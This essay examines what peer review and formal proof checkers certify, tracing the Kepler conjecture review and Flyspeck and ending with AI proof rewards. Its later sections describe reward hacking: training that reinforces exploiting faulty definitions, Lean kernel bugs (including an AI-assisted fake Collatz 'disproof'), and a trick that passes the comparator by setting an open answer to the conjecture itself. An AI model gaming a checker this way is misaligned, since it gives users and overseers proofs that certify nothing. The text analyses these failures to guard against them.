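# What large formalization projects show about trusting proofs, from the Kepler conjecture to AI proof rewards

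## What a referee certifies and what a proof checker certifies

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows from accepted assumptions. Mathematicians write proofs in prose mixed with symbols, and a journal asks an expert, the referee, to judge a proof before publishing it. Since the late 1960s, it has also been possible to check proofs by computer. Someone first rewrites the proof and its definitions in an artificial language with fixed rules, a process called *formalization*, and a program then checks each step. In January 2003 Thomas Hales announced a project to formalize his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's stack of oranges. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reported the project's completion, and other teams have since formalized several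 more very hard proofs.

AI developers now also use proof checkers to train and score systems that write proofs. How much to trust a proof that passes depends on exactly what the check certifies, and the natural comparison is with what a referee certifies.

### What referees check

Authors deliberately omit many steps from an *informal proof*, the kind that journals print. Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers. He explains that a proof with every detail written down would be too long for other mathematicians to take in, so authors write "it is easy to see that" and leave the routine part to the reader. What counts as routine depends on the reader, and the part that the author skipped can contain an error. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony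 in mathematics*, borrow a distinction between two kinds of gap from the philosopher Don Fallis. The author may have worked through the missing steps and then cut them for brevity, or may never have worked through them at all, and the printed page looks the same either way.

The referee, then, has to decide how many gaps to fill. According to Geist and colleagues, editors typically ask a single referee and give few instructions beyond a deadline. Journals that do give instructions differ. The Electronic Journal of Probability's *Guidelines for Referees* do not call for a line-by-line check unless the referee thinks one crucial, while the Annals of Statistics' *Guidelines for Referees* call for a best effort at checking the arguments. Both leave final responsibility with the authors. The American Mathematical Society's standard, which Greiffenhagen quotes, is that the referee be "reasonably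 convinced" of the paper's accuracy. One editor in Greiffenhagen's study assigned 100% of the responsibility to the author and 85% to the referee, deliberately exceeding 100% in total.

Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent about eight to ten hours on an average paper, and occasionally weeks. Many said they look for the turning points of the argument, work through those closely, and skip steps they know how to do themselves, rather than reading line by line. They may also never see the text that is published. *Accepted proofs* (2023) mentions that many referees choose not to look at the revised version because they trust the author to deal with the problems they raised. An acceptance therefore certifies that a competent person, usually working for a day or two, found the result believable and the hard parts sound.

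### What a proof assistant does instead

A *proof assistant* is software for writing *formal proofs*, which a program can check step by step against the rules of logic and a fixed list of axioms. Hales (2014), in *Developments in Formal Proofs*, names Mizar, Coq, Isabelle and HOL Light among the established ones. Most of the recent work with AI uses Lean, a newer proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013.

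Here is a short theorem in Lean, close to one that DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, discuss:

```
theorem primes_unbounded (n : Nat) :
    ∃ p : Nat, n < p ∧ Prime p := by
  sorry
```

The first two lines mean that for every natural number n there exists a natural number p such that n is less than p and p is prime, so there are infinitely many primes. Everything before `:=` is the *formal statement*. The proof belongs after `:=`, but this example has only `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean issues a warning when it finds `sorry` but lets the user continue, so that people can sketch a long argument first and fill it in later.

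Users rarely write out the elementary steps themselves. They give instructions called tactics, each of which generates a chain of inferences. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (Avigad, Commelin and colleagues, 2024) shows a proof about eigenvectors in which a few tactics generate nearly all the steps. A tactic can be long, sophisticated and full of bugs without endangering the result, because what it produces still has to pass the *kernel*, the small part of the program that accepts or rejects each step. HOL Light's kernel is only a few hundred lines of code and, as Hales and colleagues describe it, implements ten basic rules of inference on top of three axioms. The checker is *sound* if the kernel accepts only what follows from the axioms, so users need to trust only the kernel, not the whole system.

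*Axioms* are statements that a system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. One treats two propositions that imply each other as equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one lets related objects be treated as a single object. Users can add others, but a proof that relies on a false axiom cannot be trusted. The placeholder `sorry` uses an extra axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to Lean's documentation. In the editor, Lean puts a blue double tick beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the proof relies on an earlier lemma that still ends in `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which the theorem depends, directly or through other results, and `sorryAx` appears in the list if any of those proofs uses `sorry`.

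A new Lean project imports the definitions and theorems it needs from *mathlib*, Lean's main community library, instead of starting from the axioms. The library held more than 80,000 definitions and 160,000 theorems in November 2024, according to Avigad and colleagues. For a long proof, the team usually also writes a *blueprint*, a detailed informal plan that breaks the argument into small linked lemmas so that different people can formalize different parts. DeDeo and Duede found that the informal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in additive combinatorics, has seventeen labelled theorems, lemmas and similar statements, while its Lean version has at least 910 separately stated pieces.

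All this suits people who want to get the proof right. Somebody who receives a proof from a stranger or an AI system must also worry about deception, since Lean files can run arbitrary code and can redefine notation so that a theorem no longer means what it appears to mean. Lean's developers wrote the *comparator* for this case. The person who sets the problem writes a challenge file containing the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the other party submits a solution file. The tool builds the solution in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. According to its documentation, a pass guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's check. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the sandbox is secure and that nobody has tampered with the challenge file.

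### Four questions in one

"Is the proof right?" runs together four questions:

1. Is the checker sound?
2. Does the proof use only permitted axioms?
3. Does the formal statement say what its author meant?
4. Is the informal text itself correct?

A comparator pass answers the question about axioms and, if the kernel is sound, shows that the formal statement holds. It leaves the last two questions open. On the one about meaning, Lean's reference manual states that the software can establish that somebody has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

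Outsiders tend to worry most about soundness, and with reason. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week, either of which let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement. The comparator was immune to the earlier bug, but the later one worked even through the comparator, according to the release note from Lean (2026). Ramana Kumar had used the later bug in an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for generating whole numbers, and his file contained no `sorry`. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, in extracts posted by skybrian, gives the developers' account. The main defence is to run several kernels written independently by different people, because a proof that exploits a flaw in one will usually fail in another. But Kumar also showed that a single proof could exploit the later Lean bug together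 with an unrelated one in nanoda, an independent checker. Still, such errors have a definite location, and once somebody finds one, the developers can repair it and run the old proofs again.

A wrong definition is harder to catch, because no rule of logic forbids it. Suppose that someone formalizing number theory writes:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∧ ∀ m, m ∣ p → m = p
```

Under this definition, p is prime if p is greater than 1 and every number m that divides p is equal to p. The author meant "equal to 1 or to p" and forgot half of the clause. Since 1 divides every number, any prime p would have to equal 1, but p must also be greater than 1. So no number is prime in this sense, and every claim that begins "for all primes" is true because it has no counterexamples. The kernel will accept a two-line proof that all primes are even, and it will accept the same two lines as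 a proof of deep theorems about all primes.

DeDeo and Duede recount an early attempt in Isabelle to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about pairs of primes, in which no number satisfied the definition of "prime". The proof followed the informal argument faithfully but established nothing about prime numbers. Isabelle accepts a wrong definition if it is otherwise well formed, though it rejects some bad ones. For example, its tutorial gives a definition of "prime" that mentions a divisor m without saying "for every m". Isabelle rejects this definition because 4 would count as prime when m is 1 but not when m is 2.

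Testing can expose the faulty definition. An attempt to prove that 7 is prime would fail, and so would an attempt to prove `primes_unbounded`, because a claim that something exists cannot be true if there are no examples. Sidharth Hariharan, a leader of the project to formalize sphere packing in eight dimensions, told DeDeo and Duede that careful design and clever tests usually catch such bugs, but that some appear only when somebody tries something very bizarre or very deep. So evidence for *faithfulness*, agreement in meaning between the formal and the informal text, accumulates through testing, much as it does in an experimental science, and a proof of the theorem does not supply it.

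Even when the formal statement is perfect, a formal proof of it does not show that the informal text is correct. DeDeo and Duede give a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. Assume that N is the largest, multiply all the numbers up to N together and add one, and call the result M. No number from 2 to N divides M, "therefore M is prime", which contradicts the assumption. The theorem is true and every major proof assistant can prove it, but the quoted step does not follow. For N = 5, M is 121, which is 11 times 11. A formal proof of the theorem would avoid this step, but the error would remain in the informal text. For the same reason, Hales and colleagues, who formalized a reworked version of the Kepler proof, say they cannot assert that the original text is free of error.

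### The proof reward

For an AI system that learns by trial and error, a checker can supply the score. Let S be a formal statement and p the proof that the system submits. The *proof reward* is

r(S, p) = 1 if the checker accepts p as a proof of S, and r(S, p) = 0 otherwise.

Public benchmarks already score this way. In lean-eval, a collection of hard formalization problems, a problem counts as solved if and only if the comparator accepts the solution, and readable or reusable code earns no extra credit. Developers have also used looser tests. In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, a forum discussion that Rute (2025) opened, Thomas Zhu of the Seed-Prover team wrote that for benchmark results his group first checked that there were no errors or `sorry` warnings and no axioms beyond the three standard ones, then compared the final theorem with the original.

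Training on r reinforces whatever earns a 1. A human formalizer who found that two lines sufficed to prove quadratic reciprocity would suspect the definition and recheck it, because she wants to know about primes. The reward does not depend on whether the definition is right. If 300 of 10,000 training statements contain a slip like the one in `IsPrime`, a system that learns to look for contradictory assumptions gets the full reward on those 300, and training reinforces that behavior. Training would reinforce exploiting a kernel bug in the same way. Lean's manual places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the category it calls malicious, alongside deliberate attacks, and recommends the comparator for them.

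Even that tool cannot guard against a badly posed problem. Its documentation describes challenges that leave a definition for the solver to fill in, such as "the conjecture holds if and only if Answer", where the solver should set Answer to true or false. A solver can instead set Answer to the conjecture itself, prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself, and pass. The developers therefore require a further check, by a person or another program, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

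The reward r also depends only on the formal proof. If the system prints a prose explanation beside the proof, r is the same whether that explanation is sound or contains an invalid step such as "therefore M is prime".

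## How sure referees can be: the Kepler review, surveys and experiments

Two journals had already reviewed another proof of the Kepler conjecture before Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced theirs in August 1998. Jeffrey Lagarias tells the story in his introduction to *The Kepler Conjecture* (Hales and Ferguson, 2011). Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley announced a proof in 1990 and submitted it to the Annals of Mathematics, one of the most selective mathematics journals. The reviewers found difficulties, and instead of resubmitting the paper there, Hsiang sent it to the International Journal of Mathematics. That journal received it in November 1992 and published a revised version of 93 pages by the end of 1993, which Lagarias considers fast for a paper of that length and complexity. Four specialists, including Hales, objected publicly, and in 1994 Hales published a detailed critique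 with explicit counterexamples. Most of the field sided with the critics. The argument had changed between the two submissions, but its fate still seems to have depended on who refereed it.

### The Kepler review

The Annals approached Hales for his paper because its editors hoped that a complete verification of the proof would build confidence in computer-assisted proofs generally. The journal had accepted such proofs before, using teams of referees to check the computer sections thoroughly. Robert MacPherson, one of the editors, explained this in a talk reported by Thomas (2004) in *Welcome to the maths lab*.

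Hales and Ferguson had submitted about 250 pages of conventional argument and more than three gigabytes of code and data. The written part reduces a question about infinitely many balls to a question about one ball and its near neighbors. The reduced problem is still enormous, at roughly 120 dimensions by Lagarias's estimate, because about 40 balls can matter at once and each has three coordinates. Computer programs then rule out the possible counterexamples case by case. Hales, Harrison and colleagues count well over 50,000 lines of code for Hales's own calculations in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2009). Ferguson repeated many of those calculations with a separate code base of 137,000 lines. The best-known earlier result of this type is the four-color theorem, and a later computer proof of it needed fewer than 3,000 lines.

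The journal hosted a conference to start the review, and a panel of twelve, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, began work in 1999. Most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. The panel reconstructed the reasoning behind the steps of the proof, studied the assumptions that went into the programs, tested particular assertions in detail and ran some computer experiments. Every assertion they tested was essentially correct. They did not go through all the code with its inputs and outputs.

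Fejes Tóth and Lagarias (2006), in their *Guest Editors' Foreword* to the published proof, blame the kind of proof it was, with a large number of inequalities that have "little internal structure", arranged in a complicated tree of cases. The structure of an ordinary proof helps a reader, since a false lemma tends to conflict with something nearby, but a long list of unrelated inequalities offers no such help. MacPherson repeated the writer Ian Stewart's comparison of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to *War and Peace* and Hales's proof to a telephone directory.

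In July 2002 or in 2003 (published accounts differ), Fejes Tóth reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct but that the panel could not completely certify it. MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof in the future either. He wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have made a difference, but thought the question no longer mattered. He told the 2004 meeting, "We failed," but said that wherever the panel had looked, it had found everything just as Hales said. Hales (2022) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the referees became exhausted and quit.

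An abridged proof appeared in the Annals in 2005, and the detailed version filled an issue of Discrete & Computational Geometry in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The Annals had planned to print a warning with the paper but left it out, according to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*. A reader who didn't know the 2005 paper's history would therefore have seen an ordinary acceptance.

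The journal changed its policy. According to its statement on computer-assisted proofs, which Hales quotes, referees may not check the computer part line by line and will instead examine how the authors guarded against error. MacPherson compared this with how referees treat experiments, which they accept if the work meets certain standards and passes consistency checks. The editors also invited other people to prove such theorems again by different methods. Under this policy, acceptance certifies that a referee has checked the prose, but only that the authors took sensible precautions with the code.

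### A question that exposed a gap

The review of Wiles's proof a few years earlier, by contrast, had found a specific gap. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993, and the journal Inventiones Mathematicae divided the manuscript of about 200 pages among six referees. Nicholas Katz, a colleague of Wiles at Princeton, worked through the third chapter line by line that summer and e-mailed Wiles whenever he could not follow something. Wiles could usually answer quickly, but in late August Katz asked about a step that Wiles could not justify. The step required an upper bound on the size of a certain algebraic object, and the construction meant to supply that bound was incomplete. Wiles tried to repair it for about a year, at the end with his former student Richard Taylor, and in September 1994 they found a way around the gap. The Annals published the corrected proof in 1995.

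This is refereeing at its best, but the problem could easily have been missed. Katz had attended lectures that Wiles gave in the spring of 1993 to test this part of the argument, and neither of them noticed the problem then. Katz found it only when he read the text slowly enough to get stuck. This method relies on readers noticing when they don't understand something, which works well on a page of connected reasoning. The Kepler panel could use it on the 250 pages of text, but it would have been of little use on the three gigabytes, where an incorrect entry looks much like a correct one and wouldn't confuse a reader.

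### What "99% certain" can mean

If the panel's 99% is a frequency, then about one in a hundred proofs that such panels felt this sure of would be wrong. Weather forecasters can check their percentages because they forecast rain every day and then see whether it rains. Only one panel, of twelve referees, has judged a proof of this kind, so nobody can say whether its 99% is well calibrated.

Nor could the panel have computed the number from its spot checks. Take the roughly 100,000 linear programs (a standard type of optimization problem) with which the proof eliminates potential counterexamples. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten of the results were wrong and scattered at random, and that the referees tested 1,000 of them. The chance of finding no error would be about

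(1 − 0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A sample would therefore usually contain no errors even if the proof were flawed, and a single wrong result could in principle hide a counterexample. If errors were independent, 99% confidence that all 100,000 results are correct would require an error rate of at most about one in ten million, and no sample of the cases could establish a rate that low.

It is pessimistic to assume that errors are independent, though. A bug in a program tends to spoil many cases at once, so a modest number of checks has a fair chance of revealing it, and Ferguson's separate code would be unlikely to reproduce one of Hales's bugs. The referees presumably took such things into account. Their 99% is best read as the *credence*, or degree of belief, of well-informed people, based as much on their sense of where such proofs go wrong as on what they had tested.

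The referees' 99% certainty could refer to three different claims: that the conjecture is true, that the proof strategy works, or that the submitted text has no gaps. Most mathematicians already believed the conjecture. Fejes Tóth and Lagarias write that the reviewers were strongly convinced of the "essential correctness" of the approach, which is a claim about the strategy. Preparation for the formal proof later uncovered an incomplete argument in the published text, which Hales and his collaborators completed. The approach could still be essentially correct even though the text had a gap. But the gap poses a problem for the new policy's division of labor, because it was in the written mathematics rather than the code, and Thomas's report describes the theoretical part as successfully checked.

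De Toffoli (2024), in *Proofs for a Price*, questions whether proofs on paper ever give complete certainty, because the people who check them are fallible. On that view, the Kepler panel was unusual mainly because it put a number on a doubt that other referees don't mention.

### What editors expect and what referees agree on

The Kepler and Wiles reviews were exceptional in how many people they involved and how much attention they received, and there is less evidence about the refereeing of ordinary papers. In March 2009 Geist and colleagues sent a short questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals, nine each from what they judged to be the top, middle and lower tiers, and 13 replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, the editors gave an average rating of 4.5 to the importance of referees checking correctness and 4.7 to the importance of their judging novelty, though the difference means little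 with so few replies.

Of the eleven editors who said how much a referee should check, six wanted every proof checked in detail and five wanted some. One of the six added that, realistically, he was happy to find a referee who checked some. Estimates of how long checking should take ranged from 5 to 80 hours, and many editors declined to give one because papers differ too much. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average estimate was 61.3% at top journals and 42.5% at middling ones.

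The 52.3% figure is the average guess of about a dozen people about how diligent referees are. It is not an error rate, because a careless referee does no harm when the paper is right. But these people choose the referees and read their reports, and they think about half of the checking is not good. A reader cannot tell whether a particular published paper was checked well.

Editors at top journals often begin by asking senior experts for a quick opinion on a paper's importance. They arrange a full review, including the check for correctness, only if that opinion is favorable. Greiffenhagen's *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* describes this practice, drawing on the same interviews as his study of correctness. One editor in the 2009 survey wrote that sometimes almost nothing needs checking, for instance because the author is well known and it is the author's concern to submit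 a correct paper. He insisted on a full check when good results came from somebody less known.

Geist and colleagues also tried to measure reliability through agreement between referees. With a single referee there is nothing to compare, so they turned from journals to conferences, where several people score each submission. They collected data from one mathematics conference and seven in theoretical computer science, a field whose results are also theorems, and compared them with published data from neuroscience and information science. Their measure was Cohen's kappa,

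κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. They used a weighted version that counts a near miss, such as "accept" against "borderline", as half an agreement.

| Venues | κ |
|---|---|
| Mathematics conference (76 papers) | 0.78 |
| Seven theoretical computer science conferences | 0.20 to 0.56 |
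| Two neuroscience journals | 0.09 and 0.29 |
| Two information science conferences | −0.04 and 0.19 |

The scores behind this large gap are recommendations to accept or reject, which mix correctness with interest and novelty. The gap is therefore weak evidence that mathematicians can simply see whether a proof is right. Geist and colleagues note that at computer science conferences it is acceptable for referees to report that they did not check the details. Two referees can agree perfectly because they both like the theorem, even if neither checked the proof. In another paper, Geist's co-author Löwe concludes that rater agreement in peer review data cannot show whether mathematics has an exceptional kind of certainty.

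### Experiments on judging a proof

Experiments address the question more directly, because researchers can ask many mathematicians only whether the same argument is valid. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The participants disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to call the argument valid, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

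To test whether the people who accepted the argument had just missed something, the researchers showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Most did not change their minds. So the disagreement seems to have been largely about how much an author may take for granted, and less about whether anyone had noticed the step in question. An editor who appoints one referee therefore also unknowingly picks one standard for what an author may take for granted.

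In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) gave five arguments to 94 mathematicians and found strong consensus on the typical proofs, those that used standard methods of inference. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which they considered unusual. I think this consensus is compatible with the result for the calculus argument if that argument was a borderline case, chosen where standards are likely to differ, and if most published proofs are not borderline. The Kepler proof was computer-assisted, and mathematicians were still divided on proofs of that type two decades later.

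Both experiments used short arguments, so they do not show how often an expert misses a false step on page 140 of a paper. Catching such a step is the harder part of a referee's job, and it is where fatigue and trust matter. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* provides some evidence on trust. Nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments in interviews, and the researchers varied whether the supposed author was a fellow mathematician or a student. Identical arguments received different evaluations depending on the supposed author. Nine people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the result fits the case of the editor who waved through well-known authors.

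### Voevodsky's two errors

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, gave the most detailed account of the effects that trusting an author can have. In his lecture *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014), he described errors in two of his own published papers.

Voevodsky wrote "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers" in 1992 and 1993. It became part of the basis of motivic cohomology, a theory that attaches algebraic invariants to the solution sets of polynomial equations. From 1993 on, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999 and 2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material at the Institute for Advanced Study, where Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma as stated could not be saved. He proved a weaker and more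 complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

The other error lasted longer. In 1989 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about ∞-groupoids, algebraic structures meant to capture the shape of a space. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that their main result was false. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky believed they were right until the autumn of 2013. He gave two reasons why the matter stayed open for fifteen years. Simpson had a counterexample but could not point to the faulty step, so the mistake might have been in Simpson's paper instead. Voevodsky and Kapranov also had strong reputations, so other researchers stopped using the result without confronting them.

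Voevodsky said that a technical argument by a trusted author that resembles arguments known to be correct "is hardly ever checked in detail", so he did not think he had been unlucky. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* counts two errors in his roughly 60 papers and calls that not a bad margin. That ratio, about 3%, is a lower bound because it includes only the errors that came to light, one of them because Deligne was in the audience.

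Voevodsky's story also suggests that extra readers add less assurance when they are likely to miss the same errors. Many mathematicians will not rely on a theorem in their own proofs until several experts say they have checked it. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) defends this habit on the ground that different experts check a proof in different ways. If five readers each independently had an even chance of catching an error, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time (1/2⁵). But the groups that studied Voevodsky's paper were not independent in this sense. They all knew who had written it, had seen similar arguments succeed, and probably slowed down and sped up in the same places, and extra readers add no assurance about a lemma that all of them skip.

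### Use and reproof

Many mathematicians would reply that this puts too much weight on acceptance, because the real review comes afterwards. Other people build on a theorem, teach it, generalize it and find new proofs, and over decades this weeds out the false results. The Annals editors were relying on a similar process when they invited others to prove computer-assisted theorems again.

Some of the cases above support this. Specialists soon rejected Hsiang's paper. Within a few years, mathematicians extended the methods in Wiles's proof, and in doing so went over much of it again. Voevodsky himself mentioned a foundational 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch in which Andrei Suslin found a mistake soon after publication, without any special procedure. Replacing a single paragraph took 30 pages of complex argument, which became public only in 1993 and took many more years to be accepted.

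The two Voevodsky papers are harder to reconcile with the reply. Years of use did not expose the false lemma, perhaps because people who use a theorem mostly rely on its statement without checking the proof. Use exposes a false statement only if somebody applies it where it fails and notices that the result is absurd. Since a weaker lemma was enough for every application, the applications could all be true, and no contradiction would have appeared. The 1989 paper did produce a contradiction, but even that did not settle the matter. Mathematicians avoided the result, which limited the damage but left a false theorem in the literature with its proof unrefuted.

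So use seems to protect widely used results better than it protects their proofs. That may be enough for somebody who only wants to know whether the main theorems of a field are true, but it is less reassuring to somebody who needs a technical lemma from a particular paper. This protection also works slowly. Bloch's theorem had no public proof for years, and Voevodsky's false lemma stood for at least six years.

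The Kepler conjecture was a hard case for the hope that others would reprove a result, because few people had the patience to try. Hales recalls that in 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a much simpler way of dividing up space and at first appeared to claim a new proof, but his calculations turned out to be incomplete and he backed away from the claim. Lagarias's 2015 review of Hales's 2012 book, *Dense sphere packings*, describes a second-generation proof that builds on Marchal's idea and is independent of the original. Hales produced this proof himself, reworking the whole argument so that a computer could check it.

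## The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture

Hales reworked the proof for a project called Flyspeck. According to the project page, the name came from searching an English dictionary for words containing the letters f, p and k in that order, the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". Hales recalls that he launched the project in 2003 out of frustration, to bypass the referees. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow in Munich had finished the first large piece by 2006. Work on the written part of the proof began in earnest in 2008 and became a large international effort after a conference in Hanoi in 2009. The team declared the project complete on 10 August 2014.

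*Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016) describes how Hales split the written part of the proof into about 700 lemmas and put a cash bounty on each. Anyone could ask for a lemma, and Hales reran each submitted proof before adding it to the collection. A submission could contain any code, as long as it added no axioms and ended in the agreed statement. About ten people contributed proofs.

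### Revising before formalizing

Hales divides formalizers into scribes, who copy the original proof faithfully into a formal language, and revisionists, who overhaul it first. He counts himself a revisionist. Each week, until shortly before the end, he judged that revising the mathematics would advance the project more than formalizing what he had. He points out that other projects started from polished second-generation proofs, while his own proof was new and had never had the usual review.

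The biggest change was in how the proof divides the space around the balls into cells. The 1998 proof used complicated rules for this, and when Hales tried to write them out precisely, the text grew to nearly 600 pages. He feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 he switched to Marchal's cells, which made the text much shorter but required more cases and longer computer calculations. He also replaced drawings of graphs with *hypermaps*, which encode the same information as three permutations of a finite set, because permutations are much easier to formalize than curves on a surface. The inequalities the computer had to prove ended up completely different from those of 1998. The formal proof followed Hales's 2012 book on the new proof.

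Flyspeck shows that the Kepler conjecture is true, if one trusts the checking. It also supports the original proof's strategy, since the new proof keeps the same general outline. But the team rewrote the proof before formalizing it, so Flyspeck did not certify the text and code that the panel in Budapest spent years reviewing, as Hales and colleagues acknowledge.

### The statement

The formal statement describes a packing by the centers of its balls. Each ball has radius 1, so a packing is a set V of points in space, any two of which are at least 2 apart. The theorem is that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

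|V ∩ B(0, r)| ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

The left side counts the centers inside a container, a large ball of radius r around the origin. Dividing both sides by r³ gives the usual claim about density. Each small ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so the left side becomes the total volume of the counted balls as a share of the container's volume. The right side becomes π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, c/r approaches zero, leaving π/√18, about 0.74, the density of the grocer's stack.

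The theorem would be false without the error term, because a container of radius 1 with a ball at its center is completely full, with a density of 1. In larger containers, some of the counted balls stick out through the wall. Their number grows in proportion to the container's surface area, and cr² is large enough to allow for them.

Hales and colleagues chose this form to keep the statement short. It uses no volumes or limits, so a reader has fewer definitions to check. It is slightly weaker than what the proof gives, because c may depend on the packing. Hales mentions an informal calculation showing that c = 24,373 works for all packings. The theorem also does not state that the grocer's stack is the only best packing. Shifting the stack's layers gives infinitely many others of the same density.

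### Four parts

The proof has a written part and three bodies of computer calculation. As in 1998, the written part reduces the problem to one ball and its near neighbors. Give a neighbor whose center is at distance t a weight that falls steadily from 1 at t = 2, where the balls touch, to 0 at t = 2.52. It is then enough to show that the weights can never add up to more than 12:

Σ (2.52 − |v|)/0.52 ≤ 12,

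where the sum runs over all centers v at a distance between 2 and 2.52. In the grocer's stack each ball touches twelve others and the next nearest are too far away to count, so the total is exactly 12. Thirteen neighbors would break the bound only if their distances exceeded 2 by less than 0.04 on average.

To show that this cannot happen, the proof assumes that it does and joins neighbors that are close to each other. This gives a graph that can be drawn on a sphere without crossings. The written part of the proof shows that the graph must satisfy a long list of conditions, and Hales calls graphs that satisfy them *tame*. A computer search lists all the tame graphs, each of which is the outline of a possible counterexample. The final list, known as the archive, contains 18,762 graphs.

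Bauer and Nipkow verified the search, originally a Java program, in Isabelle. They rewrote it as a set of definitions in Isabelle's logic, proved that it can't miss a tame graph, ran it, and used Isabelle to confirm that every graph it produced is in the archive. The proof was needed because a missing graph could leave a real counterexample undetected. They did not need to prove that every graph the search produces is tame, because a superfluous graph only adds a fake counterexample, which a later stage eliminates.

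The later stage uses linear programs. For each graph, the geometry imposes constraints on distances and angles, and the task is to show that no arrangement of balls can satisfy them all. Hales and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy example in two unknowns:

x − √2·y ≤ π, x + y ≤ √35, x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0.

They first replace the irrational numbers with slightly more generous decimals, which gives x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15 and x + y ≤ 6. If even the looser constraints contradict each other, so do the original ones. They also give each variable an upper limit of 10. Then they multiply each constraint by a suitable weight and add up the results:

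| Constraint | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15 | 0.704 | 0.704x − 0.99968y ≤ 2.2176 |
| x + y ≤ 6 | 1 | x + y ≤ 6 |
| −x ≤ −5 | 1.705 | −1.705x ≤ −8.525 |
| x ≤ 10 | 0.001 | 0.001x ≤ 0.01 |
| −y ≤ 0 | 0.00032 | −0.00032y ≤ 0 |
| Sum | | 0 ≤ −0.2974 |

Both unknowns cancel and leave a false statement, so no x and y satisfy all the constraints.

The hard part is finding the weights, which is done outside HOL Light. An ordinary optimization program proposes approximate weights, and another program adjusts them until the unknowns cancel exactly, which explains the odd little weights in the last rows. HOL Light only has to multiply and add. A bug in the optimization program could produce weights that fail to cancel, but it could not produce a false theorem. The project had to solve 43,078 of these optimization problems, more than one per graph on average, because the constraints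 were too loose at first for about half of the graphs and the team's software had to split those problems into cases.

The remaining calculations prove nearly a thousand inequalities in up to six variables, with square roots and inverse trigonometric functions. A computer cannot try every point, so it calculates with intervals that are certain to contain the true value. Suppose we want to prove that x − arctan x is positive whenever x is between 1 and 2. There arctan x lies between about 0.785 and 1.108, so plain subtraction puts the difference somewhere between −0.11 and 1.22. This proves nothing, because the calculation allows x to be 1 in one place and 2 in the other. The method in Flyspeck starts from the midpoint instead. At x = 1.5 the difference is at least 0.517. Its slope there is at most 0.693, and its second derivative never exceeds 0.5 in size, so within a distance of 0.5 the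 difference can change by at most

0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.409.

It is therefore at least 0.108 on the whole interval. When the estimate is still too rough, the program splits the region into smaller pieces and tries again.

In the formal proof, every addition and multiplication in these calculations is a theorem of HOL Light. The 1998 code relied on the processor's arithmetic, and Hales and colleagues point out in their 2009 revision that it switched the processor's rounding direction at least 400 times. Each switch affects all the calculations that follow it, so a reader can't judge any one line without knowing what ran before. The formal version removes that problem but is much slower, and checking the inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours.

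### The errors

Hales and colleagues report that they corrected hundreds of small errors during formalization, but they don't say how many were in the published proof and how many in drafts of the new one. The 2009 revision ends with a list of errors in the published proof. Most are misprints, such as a wrong letter in a formula or 0.2274 instead of 0.02274, but some are mathematical. The definition of one constant was in the preprint but missing from the journal version, and a list of cases left one out. One lemma took a bound from an earlier theorem that does not imply it, and the repair needed a new argument and more computer calculations.

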